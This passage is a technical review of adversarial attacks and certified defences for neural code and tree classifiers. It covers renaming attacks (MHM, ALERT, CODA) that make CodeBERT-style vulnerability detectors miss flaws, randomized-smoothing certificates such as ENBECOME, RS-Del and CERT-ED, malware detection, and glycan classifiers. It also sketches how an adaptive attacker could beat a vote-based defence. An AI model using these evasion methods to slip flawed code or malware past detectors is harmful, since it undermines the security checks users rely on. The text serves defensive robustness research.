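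Newer models find more flaws in edited code than older ones did, but they do not consistently keep a larger share of their detections when code is edited. GPT-5-mini kept a much larger share than GPT-4o. Among the 2026 models, however, GPT-6 Sol lost about the same share as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Mythos 5.2 lost more than the weaker Claude models. All of these models had presumably trained on large amounts of public code, including many versions of the same projects, but this did not teach them to treat equivalent versions alike, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so.

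### The case for retraining

Retraining is still a sensible defence against known edits. It needs no new architecture, adds no computation to each prediction and works with models that take text, trees or graphs as input. A defender who sees attackers hiding flaws behind disabled blocks can generate examples and retrain within days. In Risse and Böhme's experiments, retraining recovered 69% of the accuracy lost to an edit on Devign.

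Retraining also often preserves accuracy on unedited code. SPACE raised CodeBERT's accuracy on unedited functions from 62.1% to 66.0%, perhaps because the shifts discouraged it from memorising names. Retraining does not always preserve accuracy, as the retrained Llama model shows, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns that badly balanced training examples can make a model worse on real code.

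Normalisation is the better choice for edits with an obvious standard form, such as added comments or white space. Retraining is most useful for edits that no rewriting rule can reliably undo, and generalisation matters most for these edits.

### A test of real generalisation

A convincing test would extend Risse and Böhme's design by leaving whole families of edits out of training. For example, a detector could train on renaming, comments and dead code, then be tested only on rewritten loops and conditions. The test would also keep the original functions in the training set alongside the edited copies, and train a comparison model for just as long on unedited code. Any gain over that model on the rewritten loops and conditions would then come from the other edits, not from extra training.

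The attacker should search for the most harmful edit within the family left out of retraining, rather than choose one at random. Researchers should also report how many correct answers stay correct after the edits, as well as the accuracy before and after. If edits make 200 correct answers wrong and happen to fix 150 wrong ones in a test set of 2,000 functions, accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, although the detector has changed its answer on at least 350 functions.

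The same test should include patched functions, because otherwise a detector that never changes its answer would get a perfect score for stability. Mahmud and colleagues provide a good method for testing agents, whose answers vary from run to run. They ran each agent repeatedly on both the original project and randomly edited versions, and gave confidence intervals for the difference.

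## Defect detection by voting over renamed copies

Retraining requires access to a detector's weights. A defender who can only query the detector, perhaps because another company runs it, can instead test it on many altered copies of a program and take a vote of its predictions. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues do this with ENBECOME, which changes the names in each copy. ENBECOME resisted attacks better than RoPGen and SPACE, both of which retrain the model. Han and colleagues also derived a robustness certificate, but their proof does not cover the method they ran.

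### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs a classifier on each and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made the copies by adding random noise to every pixel of an image.

Two images that differ only slightly produce nearly the same range of noisy copies, so their votes cannot differ by much. If one label has a large enough lead on the original image, no small change can overturn it. Cohen and colleagues measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and proved that the vote keeps its answer for every change smaller than

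R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.64.

The proof holds for any classifier, including networks far too large for interval analysis. Because nobody can try every noisy copy, the defender has to estimate the shares from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated probability. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the vote was 67% accurate with σ at 0.25 and 44% accurate with σ at 1. Cullen and colleagues explain that the certificate applies to the vote and not to the underlying classifier, so running the classifier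 once gives no protection.

Adding a small amount of noise to a name makes no sense. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) instead kept a few random pixels of each image and replaced the rest with a symbol meaning "no information". On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, keeping 45 gave about 97% accuracy, and at least half the test images had certificates against any change to eight pixels. ENBECOME's proof follows theirs.

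### Misspelling the names

For each program, ENBECOME does the following:

1. It picks 90% of the identifiers at random.
2. It inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in each one, making the same change wherever the name occurs.
3. It repeats this to make 100 copies, runs the detector on each and returns the most common answer.

For example, `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. Only leaf labels in the syntax tree change, and the program behaves as before if the new names do not clash with each other or with a keyword.

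In one of the paper's examples, an attacker renames two parameters of a flawed function, from `nbits` to `mp3` and from `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, and CodeBERT stops reporting the flaw. The attack depends on particular names that mislead the model, and changing a few characters in those names often makes it fail.

### MHM, ALERT and CODA

Han and colleagues tested the vote against three attacks. One of them, MHM, picks a variable and a new name at random, then keeps or rejects the change based on the model's answer and confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced MHM in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (2020).

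*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ALERT, an attack that renames variables to names a programmer might choose. ALERT uses a language model to suggest names from the surrounding code and keeps the suggestions closest in meaning to the original. It renames the most influential variables first and switches to a genetic algorithm if that fails. In a function that checks whether a buffer is empty, MHM fooled the model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, and ALERT did so by renaming it to `queue`. When both attacks chose from the same natural names, ALERT succeeded on 53.62% of functions against a CodeBERT vulnerability detector and MHM on 35.66%.

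CODA, introduced in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023), also changes a program's structure. It takes the label that the model ranks second and finds training programs with that label that are similar to the target. It rewrites the target's loops, branches, arithmetic and constants to resemble those programs, then replaces the target's names with theirs. It chooses the rewritten version by its similarity to the training programs, without testing which structure harms the model most. Its results therefore combine the effects of structural edits and renaming, and provide little evidence about an attacker who searches for harmful structures.

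### Attack success and accuracy

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for CodeBERT on defect (or vulnerability) detection and on clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The vote uses 100 copies.

| Task | Attack | Undefended | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | MHM | 36.12 | 20.50 | 23.40 | 8.80 |
| | ALERT | 46.80 | 21.47 | 29.85 | 8.74 |
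| | CODA | 44.39 | 23.34 | 28.64 | 11.70 |
| | Average | 42.43 | 21.77 | 27.29 | 9.74 |
| Clones | MHM | 8.71 | 2.19 | 5.76 | 0.95 |
| | ALERT | 17.73 | 3.92 | 10.64 | 1.36 |
| | CODA | 38.10 | 10.51 | 21.03 | 1.68 |
| | Average | 21.51 | 5.54 | 12.47 | 1.33 |

(The paper prints RoPGen's average for clones as 3.52, but its three entries average 5.54.)

CODA succeeded against the vote on 11.70% of the defect programs, slightly more than the renaming attacks. Using 1,000 copies did not help, as CODA's success rate rose to 13.32% and the average over the three attacks was 10.10%.

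The abstract reports that accuracy on defects dropped by 0.29%, but the results table shows a rise of the same size, from 61.86% to 62.15%. A difference of that size would be about eight functions in the test set of 2,700. In a separate test on 1,000 programs, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.9%, and on CodeChef, another defect data set, it fell by 4.26 points. The vote probably lowers accuracy slightly, and by more on some data.

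The defect detector was weak even before the attacks. If the success rates count only programs that it had classified correctly, the three attacks reduce its accuracy to about 36% on average without the vote and 56% with it. The 56% is barely better than always answering "safe", which is right about 54% of the time on Devign, apparently the source of these data. Clone detection is better evidence for the method, because accuracy there was 96.72% with the vote and fell very little under attack.

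The next table covers five models on defect detection, attacked with ALERT.

| Model | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, vote | ALERT succeeds, undefended | ALERT succeeds, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.86 | 62.15 | 46.80 | 8.74 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20 | 63.61 | 77.88 | 13.32 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31 | 63.10 | 79.11 | 25.46 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16 | 45.75 | 68.74 | 28.65 |
| StarCoder | 50.14 | 49.01 | 86.54 | 30.04 |

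The main results are for CodeBERT, the model against which ALERT succeeded least often after voting. ENBECOME also cut ALERT's success rate by more than half against CodeLlama and StarCoder, which are much larger language models. But neither of these two detects defects better than chance, so their results show only that their answers became more stable.

### An attacker who knows about the vote

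Han and colleagues do not describe an attack aimed at the vote. Their test is non-adaptive, because the attacks seem to have searched for names that fool a single run of the detector, and the defense then changed those names before voting.

An adaptive attacker could try each candidate name on a batch of randomly misspelled copies and keep the names that still mislead the detector on average. This would take perhaps a hundred times as many queries. The attacker could also favour long names, which stay recognisable after a few changes, or leave the names unchanged and add code that never runs.

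Simply running ALERT against the vote would not be a strong test either, because a vote can hide the information that such attacks use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, smoothed a news classifier by running it on copies of each text with different words hidden. One attack succeeded on 39.6% of texts when they counted votes, but on 52.1% when they averaged the model's scores over the copies. A small edit that helps the attack often changes no votes, so an attack guided by vote counts has no sign that the edit helped.

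The attacks were also weaker than in their original papers. CODA succeeded on 44.39% of programs against the undefended CodeBERT detector, while Tian and colleagues reported 89.58% for the same model and kind of task. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### Time per program

ENBECOME took 0.724 seconds to classify each program for defects and 1.535 seconds for clones. RoPGen and SPACE took between 0.010 and 0.016 seconds, because they run the model only once.

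Han and colleagues compare this with the time needed for retraining, which was 39 hours for RoPGen and 37 minutes for SPACE on defects. The 22 minutes of preparation they list for ENBECOME covers making copies of 1,000 test programs, but a deployed detector would have to make new copies of every program it received. With that step included, ENBECOME takes about 2.1 seconds per program for defects and 2.9 for clones. At the rate for defects, it uses less computing time than SPACE only for roughly the first 1,100 programs, and less than RoPGen for the first 69,000. Its main advantage is that it works on a model the defender cannot retrain.

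### Deriving the certificate

Suppose a program has h identifiers, and each copy keeps k of them and hides the others completely. An attacker renames r identifiers. The argument has four steps:

1. A copy that hides all r renamed identifiers is the same whether it comes from the original program or the attacked one, so the detector's vote is the same.
2. The share of copies that keep at least one renamed identifier is β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.
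3. At worst, the attacker turns every correct vote among those copies into a wrong one, so the share of correct votes falls by at most β.
4. If the share of correct votes on the original program is more than 0.5 + β, the correct label keeps its majority.

This is Levine and Feizi's bound. Han and colleagues subtract slightly less, because the attacker can only take away votes that were correct in the first place. They certify r renamings if

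p̲ − β × p̄ > 0.5,

where p̲ and p̄ are lower and upper bounds on the share of correct votes, estimated from the sample.

Take a program with seven identifiers, of which each copy keeps one, and suppose the bounds are 0.90 and 0.98. With k = 1, β is simply r/7:

- One renaming: 0.90 − 1/7 × 0.98 = 0.76, which is above 0.5.
- Two renamings: 0.90 − 2/7 × 0.98 = 0.62, still above 0.5.
- Three renamings: 0.90 − 3/7 × 0.98 = 0.48, which is too low.

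The certified radius is therefore two. Levine and Feizi's bound gives 0.76, 0.61 and 0.47, so the radius is the same.

The paper uses k both for the number of identifiers altered and for the number kept, but only the second meaning fits its results. If k counted the six altered identifiers, β would be 6/7 for a single renaming and the example would have no certificate.

Multiplying by p̄ is not valid in general, because it assumes that the detector was right no more often on copies that keep a renamed identifier than on the rest. Suppose a program has 20 identifiers, each copy keeps a different one, and the detector is right on 16 of the 20 copies. An attacker who renames the identifiers kept in seven of those 16 copies could leave the detector right on only nine, or 45%. The formula gives 0.80 − 7/20 × 0.80 = 52% and would certify the program. Zeng and colleagues, who introduced the factor,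 define it as the share of correct votes among the affected copies and use the overall share as an approximation. Han and colleagues present the approximation as a proven inequality.

### The reported radii

Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 for defects, in programs with an average of 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 for clones, with an average of 8.20. (Another table in the paper gives 1.85 for what seems to be the same CodeBERT defect detector.)

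Each program has its own radius, a whole number that may be zero, but the abstract treats 1.63 as a limit for every program. The paper does not give certified accuracy at one, two or three renamings. That accuracy could not be higher than the vote's ordinary accuracy of 62.15%.

When each copy keeps one identifier, the formula also limits the radius to less than half the identifiers. Even if the classifier labeled every possible copy correctly, 1 − r/h would be 0.5 or less once r reached half of h.

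### Hidden names and misspelled names

The first step of the derivation requires the defence to erase the identifiers it alters. Levine and Feizi's null symbol and the mask token that Zeng and colleagues put in place of words both erase what they replace, but a misspelling leaves part of the name. If an attacker renames `buffer` to `queue`, copies of the original program contain names like `bufXer` and copies of the attacked program contain names like `quZue`. The detector therefore receives different inputs and may give different answers, even on copies where ENBECOME altered every name the attacker changed.

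The guarantee therefore does not hold for the method as run. For example, suppose a detector reports a defect unless some name has more than 15 characters. A flawed function with seven short names gets 100 correct votes out of 100. At the paper's confidence level of 99.9%, this gives a lower bound of 0.933, and the formula certifies three renamings. An attacker then renames `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which has 21 characters. Most misspellings of that name still have more than 15, so most votes change and the detector misses the defect after a single renaming.

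A certificate that assumes nothing about the detector has to hold even for this one, which nobody would build. Real models have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues note that a very long name can change CodeBERT's answer, because the model splits the name into many pieces.

The published radii are better understood as a measure of how stable the detector's answers are under random misspellings of the names, but attackers do not choose names at random.

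### Repairing the guarantee

The simplest repair is to hide the names fully by replacing each altered identifier with a neutral placeholder. The proof would then apply, using Levine and Feizi's bound. But accuracy on masked text depends heavily on the task. Zeng and colleagues had to train their classifiers on such text, and with 90% of words hidden, accuracy was 91.1% on news topics but only 49.6% on film review sentiment, which had two labels. If a defect detector also needed this training, ENBECOME would lose its main advantage.

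Random renaming can also work if the new names do not depend on the old ones. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) used random renaming to estimate whether a model had misclassified a program. To obtain a certificate, the defender could draw every new name from one fixed list, excluding only the names that the copy keeps. Any copy that replaced all the attacker's names would then be equally likely to come from the original program or the attacked one. *SAFER* (2020) certifies text classifiers in a similar way, by randomly replacing words with others from sets of synonyms.

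Hiding each identifier independently would also increase the radius. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the bound for text. If each copy hides each word with probability 0.9, an attacker who changes r words can lower the share of correct votes by at most 1 − 0.9^r. With a lower bound of 0.90 on that share and seven identifiers, this certifies four renamings instead of two, because almost half the copies keep no original names.

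A defender could go further and normalise the names, replacing every identifier with a placeholder numbered by its first appearance, so that a variable becomes `v1` whether it was called `buffer` or `queue`. Renaming any number of identifiers would then leave the detector's input unchanged, and the detector would need to run only once. ENBECOME's results suggest the loss of accuracy might be small. At the highest rate of misspelling Han and colleagues tried, accuracy on 1,000 programs fell only from 64.1% to 62.9%. However, those copies still kept about a tenth of the original names, and Han and colleagues did not test a detector with every name removed.

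### Names but not structure

Even a repaired certificate would cover only edits that rename identifiers. It would count each renaming as one edit, no matter how often the name occurs, which suits programs better than counting edits to individual nodes.

It would not cover code that an attacker inserts, deletes or moves. Inserted dead code can add new identifiers, in which case the original and attacked programs no longer have the same names to hide. Changing a for loop to a while loop can leave every name unchanged, and renaming cannot undo it. For these edits, ENBECOME has only results against CODA, an attack that does not search for the most harmful structure.

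Han and colleagues describe their method as the first to give certified robustness for neural models of code. Non-exhaustive searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no other certified model of source code. Other recent work still measures robustness by testing. For example, *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) continues a model's training on code alone, using programs rewritten without changing their behavior. The resulting models are more robust when comparing or classifying programs, but they have no certificate.

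## Guarantees from random deletion, from sequences to trees

*RS-Del* deletes elements of a sequence at random, whereas ENBECOME alters only names. The certificates from *RS-Del* cover insertions, deletions and substitutions. Nobody appears to have published a version for trees, but the proof needs few changes to apply to them.

### Why deletions protect against insertions

RS-Del deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability p and takes a vote over thousands of such copies.

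Deletion alone is enough because similar sequences share a long subsequence. For example, "send the money now" and "send your money right now" differ by one substitution and one insertion, and both contain "send money now". A thinned copy of the first message has only words from this shared part if "the" is deleted, and a copy of the second does if "your" and "right" are both deleted. If each word is deleted with probability p = 0.9, that happens in 90% of copies of the first message and 81% of copies of the second. Among those copies, each text appears with the same frequency for both messages, so the classifier gives each answer with the same frequency.

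Let m be the winning label's share of the votes, and let p be the deletion probability. RS-Del proves that r edits cannot push m below m − 1 + p^r. With two classes, the label cannot change while this bound is above 0.5. Even a unanimous vote is therefore guaranteed against at most six edits when p is 0.9 and 138 when p is 0.995, so a guarantee against many edits requires deleting nearly all of the input.

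### Malware detection from one byte in 200

The RS-Del paper tests the method on MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes. It uses 1,000 copies of each file to choose the answer and another 4,000 to estimate m, with 95% confidence. The table gives results for Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs.

| Bytes deleted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
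|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | – |
| 90 | 97.1 | 6 |
| 97 | 97.4 | 22 |
| 99 | 98.1 | 68 |
| 99.5 | 96.5 | 137 |
| 99.9 | 83.7 | 688 |

With 99.5% of bytes deleted, certified accuracy was 91% against any 128 byte edits. Proving this by testing every possible edited version would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs per file.

Surprisingly, a detector can work from one byte in 200. The researchers point out that the copies together include most of the file, and that some signs of malware, such as byte frequencies, survive deletion. They also suggest that the Sleipnir2 data may be easy to classify. On VTFeed, a second collection, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% of bytes deleted and to 86.9% with 99% deleted, so the small loss on Sleipnir2 may not be typical.

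A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file. It covers the usual changes made by two published attacks that edit file headers, but other attacks change tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. In tests of six attacks with no limit on the number of edits, RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate against four, although its certificates did not cover most of the altered files.

A detector can flag a file even when only a minority of its copies are classified as malicious. Lowering the threshold from a majority to 5% raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and reduced the radius for harmless files to 10 bytes. With the underlying network adjusted to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%, the share of missed malware barely changed. This is a good trade for a malware detector, because attackers seldom want a harmless file flagged.

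### Text with several classes and different lengths

*CERT-ED* extends the method to more than two classes by also bounding how much the runner-up can gain. After r edits, the winner's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − p^r, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. Suppose p is 0.9, the winner has 55% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%. Two edits can move each share by at most 19 points, to 36% and 29%, so the winner stays ahead. Requiring the winner to keep a majority would not certify even one edit, since one edit could lower its share to 45%.

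The CERT-ED researchers tested it with RoBERTa, a language model, on five data sets.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, undefended (%) | Accuracy, CERT-ED (%) | Median certified radius (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

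Film reviews lost the most accuracy, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can decide the label. Certificates can also be harmful for such tasks. The RS-Del paper gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If the classifier's label for "He likes cat" is certified against one-word edits, the classifier must give all three sentences the same label.

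CERT-ED resisted attacks better than the word-masking method of Zeng and colleagues in 38 of 50 tests. The results were more mixed for attacks that insert or delete words, which only CERT-ED's certificates cover.

Both methods delete the same share of every input, although a long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be understood. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the deletion rate depend on length. It keeps about k words of each text, subject to a minimum deletion rate. If k is 23, a text of 230 words loses 90% of its words and a text of 1,000 words loses 97.7%. For the longer text, at most 29 substitutions can then be certified, compared with six at a 90% deletion rate.

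The proof is harder because inserting a word now changes the deletion rate for the whole text. The two texts share a part, but some thinned versions of that part become rarer after the edit. Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the winning class's votes came from the versions that become rarest. Across four data sets, their methods raised the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most two points.

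### The proof for trees

Random deletion has already been used on data other than bytes and text. *Certified Circuits* (2026) treats a data set as a sequence and deletes examples from it to certify that a method for finding the parts of a neural network behind a concept gives a stable result. Searches for a version for trees found none, and a search on tree edit distance returned only RS-Del, CERT-ED and AdaptDel. The argument below is therefore unpublished reasoning based on the proof for sequences.

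Let each node of a tree be deleted independently with probability p, with its children moving up as in an ordinary node deletion. The order of the deletions does not affect the result. Suppose an attacker uses a shortest edit script that inserts i nodes, deletes d and relabels s, so that no node needs more than one edit.

1. The script matches every node that the attacker did not insert or delete with itself. This matching preserves ancestry and order: if one node was above or to the left of another, it still is.
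2. Remove the d deleted nodes and the s relabelled nodes from the original tree, and the i inserted nodes and the s relabelled nodes from the edited one. The same forest F remains in both cases, because labels, ancestry and order determine a forest completely.
3. A random copy of the original loses all the nodes outside F with probability p^(d+s). What is left is then a randomly thinned copy of F. For the edited tree, the probability is p^(i+s).
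4. Let q be the share of thinned copies of F that the classifier gives the winning label. The remaining copies of the original can add at most 1 − p^(d+s) to the label's score m, so m ≤ p^(d+s) × q + 1 − p^(d+s). This gives a lower bound on q.
5. The edited tree's score is at least p^(i+s) × q. Substituting the bound on q gives

score after the edits ≥ p^(i−d) × (m − 1 + p^(d+s)).

This is the same bound as for sequences. For example, suppose the attacker deletes b from a(b(c, d), e) and relabels e as x, producing a(c, d, x). The common forest is a(c, d). With p = 0.9 and m = 0.95, q is at least (0.95 − 0.19) / 0.81, or about 0.938. The edited tree has one node outside the forest, so its score is at least 0.9 × 0.938, or about 0.844.

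### Five certified edits

For a fixed number of edits r, relabelling gives the lowest bound, because each relabelled node is outside the common forest in both trees. The worst case is therefore m − 1 + p^r, as in RS-Del. With two classes, m = 0.95 and p = 0.9:

- After five edits, the score is at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.5905 = 0.5405, so the answer cannot change.
- After six edits, the bound is 0.95 − 1 + 0.5314 = 0.4814, so there is no certificate.

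A certificate limited to one kind of edit can cover more edits. The score is still at least 0.505 after six insertions, and its lower bound stays above 0.5 for up to 21 deletions. Lowering the threshold also increases the number of edits that can be certified. If a detector flags a tree when more than 5% of copies look malicious, the same m and p certify 21 edits of any kind.

In practice, a defender would have to replace m with a lower bound estimated from a sample. AdaptDel's bounds depend only on the sizes of the two inputs and of their common part, so a deletion rate that varies with tree size should also work.

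Random deletion gives weaker guarantees for small trees. With a deletion probability of p = 0.9, a 100-node tree keeps ten nodes on average, and at most six edits can be certified. To keep an average of ten nodes from a 20-node tree, p must be 0.5, and then no sample of votes can certify even one relabelling.

### Missing roots and broken programs

With p = 0.9, nine copies in ten lose their root, which usually leaves several separate trees. A defender can add an artificial root that the method never deletes. This doesn't affect the proof, because every tree has the same artificial root. Paaßen's recursive network could accept any number of trees under this root, but the two-child tree-LSTMs that ARC certifies could not.

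A program's tree will also almost never be valid code once 90% of its nodes are deleted. The proof still holds for any classifier that returns an answer for every forest, but this rules out classifiers that must compile or run each copy. RS-Del excludes detectors that run programs for the same reason. A normaliser that needs a valid program can still run before the deletions, but the certificate then counts edits to the normalised tree.

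It is less certain that a classifier could learn from such copies. At p = 0.9, a given parent and child both survive in only 1% of copies, so a loop rarely appears together with its condition. Long-range ancestry survives better, because any two remaining nodes keep their relation however many nodes between them are deleted. A classifier would probably lose little accuracy if it depends mainly on which labels a tree contains, but it could lose a lot if it depends on exact local structure. RS-Del trained its networks on thinned files, and a defender would likewise have to train on thinned trees.

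### Thousands of runs per input

Certifying the 13,904 Sleipnir2 test files with 95% of bytes deleted took an unoptimised implementation 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, while the undefended network processed all of them in five minutes. If a classifier's running time is proportional to the number of nodes, 5,000 thinned copies at p = 0.9 take about as long to process as 500 full trees.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces computation by weakening the guarantee. It replaces most certificates with a quick test, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold chosen using a set of unaltered inputs. On ImageNet photographs, this cut the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51, 50 of which choose the label, but the share of images approved fell from 70% to 56%. Running the full certificate whenever the quick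 test failed raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

Their method needs only upper and lower bounds on how far edits can move a score, so it should work with the bounds for trees. But the guarantee applies only to the average over future inputs. In the ImageNet test, the guarantee allowed up to 5% of inputs to pass the low-compute test even though an attacker had changed their label. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the guarantee does not hold separately for each class. If one file in a thousand is malicious, the average could stay below 5% even if every malicious file got through.

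### Whole branches

Copying pages into a PDF is one subtree edit, but adding every path that Chen and colleagues' detector has under /Pages takes at least 1,195 node edits. Certifying robustness to that many edits of any kind would require a deletion probability p above 0.9994, which would leave fewer than one node in 1,700.

A defender could delete whole branches instead of nodes. RS-Del similarly deleted each machine instruction as a unit and obtained a median radius of 137 instructions. If each branch directly below a PDF's root is one element, changing a branch counts as one substitution however many nodes it contains. The RS-Del certificate then applies directly to subtree distance.

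However, many PDFs have only a few such branches, and one of them may hold all the evidence. If a detector recognises a malicious file only when the OpenAction branch survives, m is at most 1 − p. The bound for one changed branch, m − 1 + p, is then zero or less, so no certificate is possible. The bound for i new branches, m × p^i, is always positive, so a detector with a low threshold could still have certificates against a few added branches.

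Limiting the guarantee to insertions also helps with single nodes, provided the defender starts from the tree that arrives. Undoing the attacker's insertions means deleting nodes, and the bound falls slowly for deletions. Suppose all 4,000 copies of an incoming tree are labeled "harmless" at p = 0.9. Then, at 95% confidence, the original would have had the same label if the attacker had added up to 61 nodes. At p = 0.995, the limit is about 1,297 nodes, enough for the paths under /Pages. The detector would need nearly unanimous votes on trees that had lost 99.5% of their nodes, and nobody has tested whether that is realistic.

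### Certified graph classifiers

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) is the most closely related work on graphs. It deletes nodes and links at random and certifies robustness against added nodes. However, it labels individual nodes in a large graph, whereas a tree classifier labels the whole tree. It also removes a node together with its links, without joining the node's children to its parent, so the argument about a common forest does not apply.

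*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) certifies whole graphs. According to the RS-Del paper, the guarantee covers insertions and deletions of links and node attributes, but not of nodes. Checking whether an attack stayed within a given edit distance is also NP-hard for general graphs, but for ordered trees a defender can compute the distance exactly.

*AGNNCert*, which votes over parts of a graph, gives exact certificates that cover deleted nodes as well as added ones. One version assigns each node to a group by the node's number, so changing one node affects at most one vote, however many links it has. With 30 votes, accuracy on graphs of C and C++ functions was 69%, compared with 70% for the undefended network. This is a weak result, because a classifier that always answered "vulnerable" would be right about 60% of the time.

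AGNNCert does not work well on trees, for two reasons. First, deleting a node with 20 children adds 20 new links to its parent, so one node edit can count as 21 changes. Second, inserting a node can renumber all the nodes after it and move them to different groups. The AGNNCert paper describes a similar difficulty with comparing programs, where edits that preserve behaviour can change many node numbers.

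A defender might avoid both problems by grouping nodes by label. For each group, the method would delete all other nodes, let their children move up and classify the remaining forest, with each classification counting as one vote. Inserting or deleting a node would change at most one vote, and relabelling a node would change at most two. If the vote were 25 to 5, the result would stay the same with up to nine votes changed.

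This would also limit the effect of larger edits. Adding a thousand nodes with only four different labels would change at most four votes, and renaming a variable throughout a program would change at most two. The certificate would be exact and would need one run per group. However, each vote would depend on only a few labels, so the classifier could not use relations between nodes in different groups. This reasoning is also untested, and the classifier's accuracy could be poor.

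### Can a defender rely on a certificate?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may create a false sense of security, partly because a guarantee for one measure of distance can imply little about another. They show this for different ways of measuring changes to images. The same problem arises in trees with node edits and subtree edits, since an attacker facing a certificate for five node edits can paste in a branch of more than five nodes with one subtree edit.

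They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows a certified radius can avoid searching within it, and the same researchers used this information to guide attacks in earlier work. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Their broadest objection is that a certificate does not show whether someone has already altered the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a use of certificates that partly answers this. Suppose an attacker can make at most five edits, and the tree that arrives has a certified radius of at least five. The original tree is then within that radius, so the classifier gives both trees the same label. If it was right about the original, it is still right. The defender does not need to know whether an attack took place, and can send trees without a large enough radius for other checks.

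Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the defender knows the attacker's limit. The dispute is about whether such limits are realistic. They often are not for malware, since four of the six attacks tested in RS-Del changed far more bytes than the certificates could cover. A limit is easier to justify when large edits would defeat the attacker's purpose or be obvious to a person.

Defenders of certificates can also reply that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues agree in principle, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other defences. RS-Del's results partly support both sides. Random deletion made several attacks less successful far beyond the certified radius, but the certificates did not cover those attacks, so only testing could show the benefit.

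## Glycan classification and guarantees from edit distance

A classifier that already uses tree edit distance can certify a tree with one subtraction, whereas random deletion needs thousands of runs. The subtraction is enough because a node edit changes any distance by at most one. This method suits glycans, which are small enough for a computer to find exact distances quickly but often too small to classify reliably after heavy deletion.

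### What the glycan tasks predict

Cystic and Leukemia, the two glycan datasets in the 2019 attacks, come from the KEGG database, and the task is to separate molecules associated with cystic fibrosis or leukaemia from benign ones (Paaßen, Gallicchio and colleagues, 2018, *Tree Edit Distance Learning via Adaptive Symbol Embeddings*). Each node label names a sugar, with 29 possible labels in Cystic and 57 in Leukemia. The labels do not record which positions a bond joins, so two different glycans can have the same tree.

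Neither task involves diagnosing a patient. *Understanding glycan structure and function through artificial intelligence* (Coff, Bashir and Bojar, 2026) reviews disease studies, which mostly start from the amounts of many glycans in a blood or tissue sample and often use ensembles of decision trees. An error in that input changes a measured amount rather than the tree that represents a glycan.

For single glycans, researchers now mainly use graph networks and transformers. SweetNet, from *Using graph convolutional neural networks to learn a representation for glycans*, treats bonds as nodes too. GIFFLAR, from *Higher-Order Message Passing for Glycan Representation Learning* (2024), adds the atoms inside each sugar. In *GlycanGT*, Kitani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to fill in hidden sugars and bonds in 83,739 glycans, then gave its output to a support vector machine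 or boosted decision trees. GlycanGT scored 0.844 (1 is perfect) at predicting whether a glycan provokes an immune response, while the next best model scored 0.705. GlycanGT was slightly worse than two older networks at predicting how a glycan attaches to a protein.

### Measurement errors and single sugars

One search of arXiv and one of PubMed found no defence for glycan classifiers, and no adversarial test of them other than Paaßen's. A search of arXiv also found no robustness test on RNA secondary structures, the nested folds that a strand of RNA forms with itself. The searches did not cover other biomedical trees, such as evolutionary trees.

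The closest work is on sequences. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Robustness in Covid-19 Genome Sequence Classification* (2022) simulates sequencing-machine errors and measures their effect on classifiers. Simulating errors suits glycans better than simulating deliberate attacks, because errors in the data are common and few people would gain from fooling a glycan classifier.

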